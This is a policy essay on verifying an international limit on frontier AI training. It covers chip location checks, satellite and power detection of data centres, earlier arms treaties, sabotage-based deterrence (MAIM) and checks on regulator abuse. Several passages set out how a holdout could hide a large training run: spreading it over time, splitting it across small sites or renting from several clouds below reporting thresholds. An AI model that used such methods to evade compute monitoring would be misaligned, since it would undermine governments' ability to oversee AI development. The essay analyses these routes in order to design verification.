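To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within four milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 600 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because a busy network could have delayed it. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated the technique on H100 chips.

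Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. At the end of November 2026, it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

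The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The bill would help officials find a smuggled chip but would not let them switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

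China might object to American tracking software. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies this. A treaty would need a tracking design that engineers from both countries had examined.

A register would also start after many chips had already been smuggled. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that smugglers took $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips.

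### A hidden training run

Suppose a holdout wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP in secret, and each of its chips delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. One chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so the holdout needs about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. That is roughly the number the smugglers moved in those three months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips draw about 45 megawatts, as much as about 37,000 American homes.

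Satellite images would probably reveal a site that large unless it was disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size is a fairly small building with cooling towers normally found on a much larger one. They cite an image-recognition program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

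Electricity records are weaker evidence. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts, and aluminium smelters and paper mills also use power around the clock. An inspector who saw a steady load of 45 megawatts would know where to look, but not what was inside.

The run also gets easier to hide as algorithms improve. Under the table's assumptions, the compute needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year.

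| Years from now | Compute needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Good, unless someone disguises the site |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW | Fairly good |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW | Poor |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | Very poor |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.2 MW | Almost none |

On these numbers, the run falls below 10 megawatts after about 16 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of efficiency gains ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the highest rate, satellites would no longer be able to detect the run after less than five months.

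The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips might still escape detection. Investigators can trace most of the world's chips to the companies that own them, but perhaps a million have no known owner, enough for about 30 runs like the one in the example.

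### How long monitoring would work

A holdout could also make a run less visible by spreading it over a year instead of 90 days, which would require only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts at the start. Or it could divide the run among 32 sites with 1,000 chips each, none of which would stand out on a satellite image.

Dividing a training run between sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that newer methods need about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, and that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents. Those models are at most a hundredth the size of the trillion-weight model described earlier, and nobody knows whether the technique can keep up with the frontier. The paper still warns that frontier training could become hard to detect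 physically within a decade. A developer could also rent from several cloud companies and keep each part of the run below the reporting threshold. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored computer clusters and asking internet providers to watch for unusual data transfers, though a skilled holdout might disguise them.

Monitoring might also last longer than 16 months, because the efficiency gains may depend on the growth in compute that an agreement would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large training runs more than small ones, so progress might slow if developers stopped using more compute each year. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers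 may have found methods suited to large runs because they were looking for them. Under a limit, they might get better at small runs.

A violation also has to give the violator an advantage. If an agreement froze training at today's frontier, a holdout that secretly used 10²⁶ FLOP would gain nothing others didn't already have. To get well ahead, it might need 10²⁷, which would take about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts. If efficiency tripled every year, the power needed for that run would take about three and a half years to fall to 10 megawatts. American negotiators judged nuclear treaties in much the same way in the 1980s. They expected to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, but not to catch every hidden missile.

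So satellite monitoring might work for one to four years, with the longer figure applying to models well beyond today's frontier. An agreement could extend that period by restricting research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks some such restriction would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, since the number who can advance the frontier is fairly small. But governments would find it much harder to police ideas than chips, particularly once AI systems can do the research. The IAEA took four years to set up, and if an AI agency took as long, satellite monitoring might stop being useful by the time it opened.

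Verification also becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and its weights are easy to copy. Barnett calls proving that a developer has deleted every copy an unsolved problem. He works at MIRI, which wants an international halt, so his conclusion that governments should act early suits his employer. But anyone who wants to keep a model contained faces the same difficulty, so a treaty has to stop the training run.

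### What four earlier treaties achieved

Dasdan argues that AI compares badly with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on every feature that made agreements on those weapons possible, and he calls verification impossible. The record of those agreements, and of the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer, is more mixed than he suggests.

| Treaty | How members check | Who stayed out or broke the rules | Cost of staying out |
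|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and Iraq cheated as a member | Restrictions on nuclear trade, which suppliers lifted for India in 2008 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No inspections | Israel and a few others are outside it, and the Soviet Union cheated as a member | Almost nothing |
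| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Members report their own production, and scientists measure the atmosphere | Every UN member state has joined, but some Chinese factories broke the rules | A ban on trade in the gases and some products that contain them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Inspectors visit weapons stores and chemical plants | Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, Israel has not ratified, and Syria cheated as a member | A ban on trade in certain chemicals |

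Iraq built a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared sites. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then created the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors much wider access, though states can choose whether to accept it. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

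The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, and it then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at apparently civilian institutes under an organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not learn the programme's scale until 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. None of the programme's other workers had exposed it in that time. A small secret AI laboratory in an authoritarian country might stay hidden for just as long.

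By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, 72,000 tonnes in total, under the supervision of inspectors. But Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, later used chemical weapons again, according to the treaty organisation's investigators. The convention lets any member request an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice. No member has ever done so, perhaps because accusing another government is politically risky. An AI treaty might do better to schedule some inspections at random, so that no government has to make an accusation.

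The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, yet it was the most successful of the four. Members stopped trading in the banned gases with countries outside the treaty, a fund paid poorer countries' costs, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. In 2018 scientists reported that one of the gases, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government took action.

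A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, and a government that gave up more capable AI would have no substitute for it. The trade ban and the fund would be easier to copy, since many countries need foreign chips and cannot afford frontier models.

Model weights and algorithms are hard to control, as Dasdan says, because a small hidden sample can be enough, as with germs. But a data centre that draws 45 megawatts is more like a uranium enrichment plant. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. For the next year or more, inspectors would be looking for large data centres, which they know how to find. As training runs shrink, their task would become more like enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention.

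### Chip denial and sanctions

Detecting a violation gives others a chance to respond. In the earlier example, a developer that secretly ignored a limit gained five steps a year on a rival that obeyed it. If inspectors exposed the violation after three months, the rival could return to full speed, and the cheat's lead would be little more than one step. Quick detection therefore discourages cheating even when nobody can punish the cheat, as long as a small lead isn't decisive.

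Governments can also refuse to sell chips to a holdout. A profit-driven developer would usually give in, because it needs more chips to train new models and serve more customers. A state that wants power might accept years of slower progress while it built its own chip factories, as China is doing. Refusing to sell chips would slow a religious developer too, but it would not affect the chips a holdout already has, and it would become less effective as training gets cheaper. The 1,200 chips in the three-year example would cost about $36 million, less than 4% of Aum Shinrikyo's estimated wealth in 1995. Barnett would let small buyers buy fewer chips directly and offer them rented computing power instead.

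Economic sanctions, such as frozen bank accounts and trade bans, put the most pressure on developers that need foreign customers, banks and investors. Sanctions against governments have had mixed results. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and soon after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has carried out five more tests. Its leaders apparently consider the weapons essential to their survival. They have noted that rebels with NATO support overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, eight years after he gave up his programme.

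Sanctions could backfire against a developer or government that considers AI sacred, as the Iranian survey on nuclear energy suggests. They might still deprive such a group of money and equipment, so governments should choose them for that effect and not expect them to change anyone's mind.

Neither measure would work well against the United States or China. Both have a veto in the UN Security Council, and most countries could not afford to stop trading with either. If one of them broke an agreement, the other's main peaceful response would be to stop complying too.

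### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think the two countries will restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang described a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert interference, such as degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each state would know this, so none would try to get decisively ahead.

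The name MAIM recalls mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that everyone would notice, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on whatever its spies can find out.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers this the plan's main weakness. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for a government to confirm what it has seen, and a dozen or more laboratories may be hard to watch at once. A spy who can judge how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, which would speed up the race.

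A government would also make mistakes. Suppose 2% of a rival's large AI projects are real attempts at superintelligence, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of these but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 real attempts and 98 harmless projects. If the government attacked every flagged project, about five out of six attacks would hit the wrong target, and each could start a war. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late to stop a real attempt.

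Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also objects that red lines are unclear, that it is difficult to prove who carried out an attack, and that it is uncertain whether the victim could retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the mutual sabotage plan assumes there is a stage of development that outsiders can recognise and at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence.

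Defenders of MAIM reply that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a state with superhuman AI scientists might quickly invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, so those rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. That is plausible and a good argument for agreeing in advance on red lines and warning channels, but it doesn't show that the threats would keep the peace. MAIM would need much of the same information as a treaty, and its supporters want more openness about data centres. If both governments were willing to share this information, they could use it to verify an agreement without planning to attack each other.

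Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has mostly just delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians believe the attack made Saddam Hussein pursue nuclear weapons more seriously and more secretly. A holdout could recover even faster from an attack on a data centre if it kept copies of its weights elsewhere.

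Sabotage is usually unnecessary against a developer driven by profit, because investors and insurers would abandon a company whose data centre might be bombed, and its own government could close it with a court order. The sabotage plan is meant for states that want power. It might work on a state that would accept parity with its rivals rather than risk losing its best data centres. But a state that feared falling permanently behind could hide its project or attack first.

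Threats would be least likely to deter a developer that believed it was carrying out a divine task, and an attack might confirm its belief that it had dangerous enemies. Destroying its data centre would still delay it, but police could seize its chips much more safely unless a state was protecting the group. They would need to act on the evidence sooner than the Japanese police did with Aum.

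## What keeps a regulator from abusing its power

A regulator that could inspect every data centre, cut off any developer's chips and send police to seize its machines would have more power over AI than any developer has today. Its failures could therefore be worse than a developer's. The people running it might also pursue wealth, power or religious goals. An official may hope for a well-paid job at a company he regulates, a president may use safety rules to punish a critic, and a devout government may ban models that contradict its beliefs.

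Daniel Faggella argues in *Regulation of AI as a Means to Power*, an Emerj essay from about 2019, that regulators are as self-interested as innovators. He predicts that companies will seek power through innovation while they can and turn to regulation when they fall behind. In 2026, however, the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, both proposed federal laws, which fits poorly with his prediction. Faggella still wants a balance of power rather than leaving AI to the companies, and he thinks weaker groups often speak for most people even when their motives are selfish.

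Suppose AI has a 2% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, and a global regulator would remove that danger but have a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over 50 years, the chance of disaster without the regulator is 64%, and the chance of tyranny with it is 39%. Nobody knows the real yearly figures, and if these two were swapped, the regulator would be the greater danger. But the tyranny matters so much in this example only because it is permanent. The most useful safeguards are therefore those that let people correct or remove a regulator that goes wrong.

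### Peter Thiel's argument

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has made the best-known case for fearing the regulator more than the technology. In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he argued roughly as follows.

1. Since 1945, people have known that technology could destroy civilisation.
2. If they are frightened enough, they will accept a world government that promises to prevent this.
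3. To stop dangerous AI, that government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. Nobody outside it could check its power, and nobody could move away from it.
5. Power without a check becomes tyrannical.

Therefore fear of a catastrophe could lead to a worldwide tyranny.

Thiel adds that not developing risky technologies would be even more dangerous. In an economy that doesn't grow, people can gain only at one another's expense, and he thinks this pushes politics towards autocracy. He also suspects that a world government might fail to prevent the catastrophe anyway.

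Thiel's argument so far does not require religious belief. The theological part identifies the tyranny with the Antichrist, a deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power before the end of history. Thiel draws on two old novels in which a charismatic Antichrist takes over the world, but neither novelist explains how. Thiel thinks he would do it by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters.

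In private lectures in 2025, Thiel called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes him saying that a modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

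Lichtenberg objects that this closes the debate, because nobody can discuss a rule's merits with people who think its supporters are serving the Antichrist. The theology also makes good intentions suspect, since the Antichrist is supposed to look kind. But Lichtenberg reads too much about technology into Thiel's latest essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, written with Sam Wolfe and published in First Things. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his rival, the theologian Hans Küng, and mentions AI only in a list of dangers that frighten young people. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict, but the secular argument doesn't depend on what Benedict believed.

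Thiel would benefit if people accepted his argument. Lichtenberg notes that Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies, and that Palantir's business depends on light oversight of surveillance technology. Thiel therefore profits from selling governments the kind of tools he fears a world government would use. As with Amodei's proposals, Thiel's interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

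### How well the secular argument holds up

The second premise has a poor record at the global level. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In the eighty years since nuclear weapons appeared, fear of them has led countries to sign treaties and create an inspection agency, but not to form a world government.

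Fear has done more to expand the power of national governments. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the National Security Agency later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A worse AI incident could have a similar effect. Wiblin expects that after a severe one, the public might want politicians to interfere with AI companies for its own sake, and that many of the legislators involved would know little about AI. He advises people to draft good laws beforehand. That would also be a sensible precaution against Thiel's scenario, because legislators are more likely to include safeguards when they aren't panicking.

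The third premise is false today but could become truer. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a regulator can monitor large data centres and about ten developers instead of everyone's computer use. But as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous training run will need far fewer chips, and MIRI's draft treaty would already monitor quite small groups of chips. Thiel's warning about surveillance therefore applies much more to a permanent halt than to tests before release.

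Many of the proposed bodies also lack the kind of power described in the fourth premise. Hassabis's standards body could eventually keep a model off the American market, but it couldn't tax anyone or make arrests. An organisation that certified countries would rely on their governments for enforcement, and a country could withdraw. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. A right to withdraw makes a treaty less useful to a would-be tyrant, though also less effective against holdouts. The proposal for a single international laboratory is much closer to what Thiel fears, because it would put all advanced AI development under one management.

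Thiel doubts that a powerful international body would stay limited. In the Hoover interview, he argues that subsidiarity, the principle of leaving each problem to the smallest unit that can solve it, would not protect people because problems such as nuclear weapons would all go to the highest level of government. But an international body could control large training runs while national governments kept control of taxes, schools and police.

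Thiel hopes for a *katechon*, a biblical term for a power that holds the Antichrist back. This remedy has a similar danger, because a country strong enough to prevent a world government might be strong enough to become one. According to Reason, Thiel himself considers the United States the natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist. *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025) warns against treating any political power as a sacred restrainer.

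### Bostrom on surveillance and world government

Bostrom argues that better policing and stronger global governance would protect people from many possible dangerous technologies, and that the case for them is stronger the more likely such a technology is to appear. He also lists serious drawbacks and declines to give an overall verdict, so Thiel overstates Bostrom's position by treating him as an advocate of world government.

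The most extreme example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around their neck. Software would analyse the recordings and alert officials to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. He warns that such a system could help despots and let an intolerant majority persecute people who live differently. If one ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never let anyone try an alternative.

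A surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave governments only days to respond. Bostrom considers building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a future ruler would only have to switch it on. He thinks it might still be safer than what frightened governments would build during a crisis.

One proposal is for the system to work only if several independent parties consent. This would make abuse much less likely, but any one of those parties could cause a delay in an emergency.

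Bostrom says mass surveillance may be necessary whenever individuals or small groups gain an easy means of mass destruction. He doesn't recommend it for any existing technology, and suggests that governments might start with smaller steps, such as tracking dangerous laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who use it. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay, complains that critics often misread Bostrom, but describes his view too narrowly, saying he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single person could cause a pandemic that killed billions.

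Thiel's followers have better reason to worry about another passage, in which Bostrom writes that one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be sufficient as far as his hypothesis is concerned. A regulator could therefore meet his safety requirements without any legitimacy.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator can also end up serving the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to five companies and costs 330 million consumers the same amount in total. Each company gains $200 million, so it will hire lobbyists, but each consumer loses only about $3, which few will notice.

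Companies can capture a regulator without bribery, because officials may depend on them for information, hope to work for them later or gradually come to share their outlook. The resulting rules can be too strict for newcomers. Between 1938 and 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board didn't allow any new airline to join the major carriers. Rules can also be too weak for everyone. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

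Critics accuse the leading AI companies of proposing rules that favour themselves, and some evidence supports this. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $60 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would also hold back his Chinese competitors.

But California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so newcomers avoid most of that cost. Amodei's plan would also be hardest on the leading company, because it includes a waiting period and lets the government block training runs. A company that only wanted to keep newcomers out would have little reason to propose either measure.

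Companies have proposed weaker legislation than their leaders have called for in essays. Neither the industry draft that Anthropic promoted in October nor OpenAI's blueprint would give the government a general power to block models. Trump's June order also moved towards the shorter review that some in the industry wanted. So the evidence from 2026 points more to companies weakening rules than to companies using strict rules against newcomers.

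Officials can abuse their power without help from industry, and critics said the Commerce Department did so with its unexplained order to Anthropic in June. Making a regulator more independent of companies doesn't solve that problem, and could make it worse if the regulator then answered only to the president.

### Courts, expiry dates and published reasons

One protection is to divide the work. A legislature could set the goals, an agency could write the detailed rules, independent experts could test the models, and a court could impose the penalties. A corrupt or vindictive official would then have to persuade people who don't work for him. American law already requires some of this. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that when the SEC seeks fines for fraud, it must take the case to a jury instead of its own judges.

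Dividing the work takes time, which matters if a model is dangerous. A law could let the regulator suspend a model for two weeks on its own authority, then require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its 18-day order before a judge.

Courts are a weaker check when they hear only one side. The secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 government applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made officials change some of the others. Since 2015, it has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. An AI regulator would often rely on classified evidence too, so the law that creates it should provide for such lawyers.

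Expiry dates, or sunset clauses, force legislators to decide whether a power is still necessary, but legislators often renew it. The Patriot Act set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. Congress repeatedly renewed the power used to collect phone records in bulk. The expiry date helped end that collection in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden had revealed it to the public two years earlier.

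A sunset clause can also end something useful. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, and federal inspections stopped. An AI law could avoid this by setting an early expiry date only for emergency powers and making incident reporting and routine inspections permanent.

Courts and expiry dates are more effective when the regulator publishes its reasons. It could publish its criteria before testing a model, then its conclusion and main reasons afterwards. If some details might help an attacker or a competitor, it could share them only with a court and with legislators who have security clearance. It could also publish how often it blocks each company's models, which would help outsiders notice favouritism.

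### Giving other countries a say

An agreement between only the United States and China would save time, but people in other countries would share the risk of a disaster, and the agreement might restrict their access to chips. The two governments could also use safety as an excuse to keep other countries dependent on them.

Existing treaties offer ways to share power. The IAEA's whole membership elects 22 of its 35 board members, and the outgoing board chooses the other 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, tightening limits on a gas by vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. An AI agreement could similarly require a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without. Neither group could then impose limits on the other, but either could block a necessary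 change. For emergencies, members could let a smaller committee order a short suspension.

### Several overlapping authorities

Another option is to have no supreme regulator. In polycentric governance, several authorities make and enforce rules independently, often for overlapping groups of people. Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures that communities had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share.

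| Ostrom's condition | Whether frontier AI meets it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Yes for large training runs, no for open-weight models |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possible, because national laws can differ |
| People subject to the rules can help to change them | Yes for developers, but most people at risk have little influence |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Barely, because evaluators need the companies' permission |
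| Penalties that start small and increase | Suitable for late reports, but not for a disaster |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts within countries, but little between them |
| Governments respect the group's right to organise | Only partly, because competition law limits agreements between companies |
| Smaller bodies work within larger ones | Partly, through state, national and EU law |

The analogy has limits because a village that overfishes its lake mainly harms itself and usually has several seasons to notice, while an AI developer can harm people everywhere and might not get a second chance. When Ostrom applied her ideas to climate change in 2009, she argued that cities, companies and countries shouldn't wait for a global treaty. But she acknowledged that polluters could move to places with weaker rules and that some people would benefit from others' efforts without contributing.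 Developers could exploit differences between AI laws in the same way.

Whether several authorities are safer than one depends on how they combine their decisions. Suppose each independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model and a 10% chance of blocking a safe one.

| Who decides | Dangerous model approved | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10% | 10% |
| Three, and any one can block | 0.1% | 27% |
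| Three, and any one can approve | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three, by majority | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The majority rule does better than a single authority on both counts. It also protects against capture, because a company or a president would need to control two authorities instead of one. But much of the benefit would disappear if all three relied on the same flawed test.

Today, a developer needs only one permissive country to release an open-weight model to the world, as if any one authority could approve it for all. Overlapping authorities therefore need a few common minimum rules, especially about publishing dangerous weights, but each could set stricter rules for sales in its own territory.

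### Whom the public trusts

Americans want more AI regulation but don't much trust politicians or companies to provide it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more. People were most likely to trust experts independent of government and the industry to regulate AI. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters have found similar concerns.

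*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in October on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either major party would handle AI better than the other, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of large technology companies also crosses party lines.

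CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people tended to want companies and the government to manage AI together, and doubted that companies would act responsibly on their own. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, although many also wanted development to slow down. A regulator would find it hard to satisfy both demands without an agreement with China.

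The preference for independent experts supports using them to test models. But someone with legal authority would still have to appoint them and act on their findings, so the public would have to rely partly on politicians it distrusts. All of these surveys also covered only Americans, about 4% of the people a worldwide agreement would affect.
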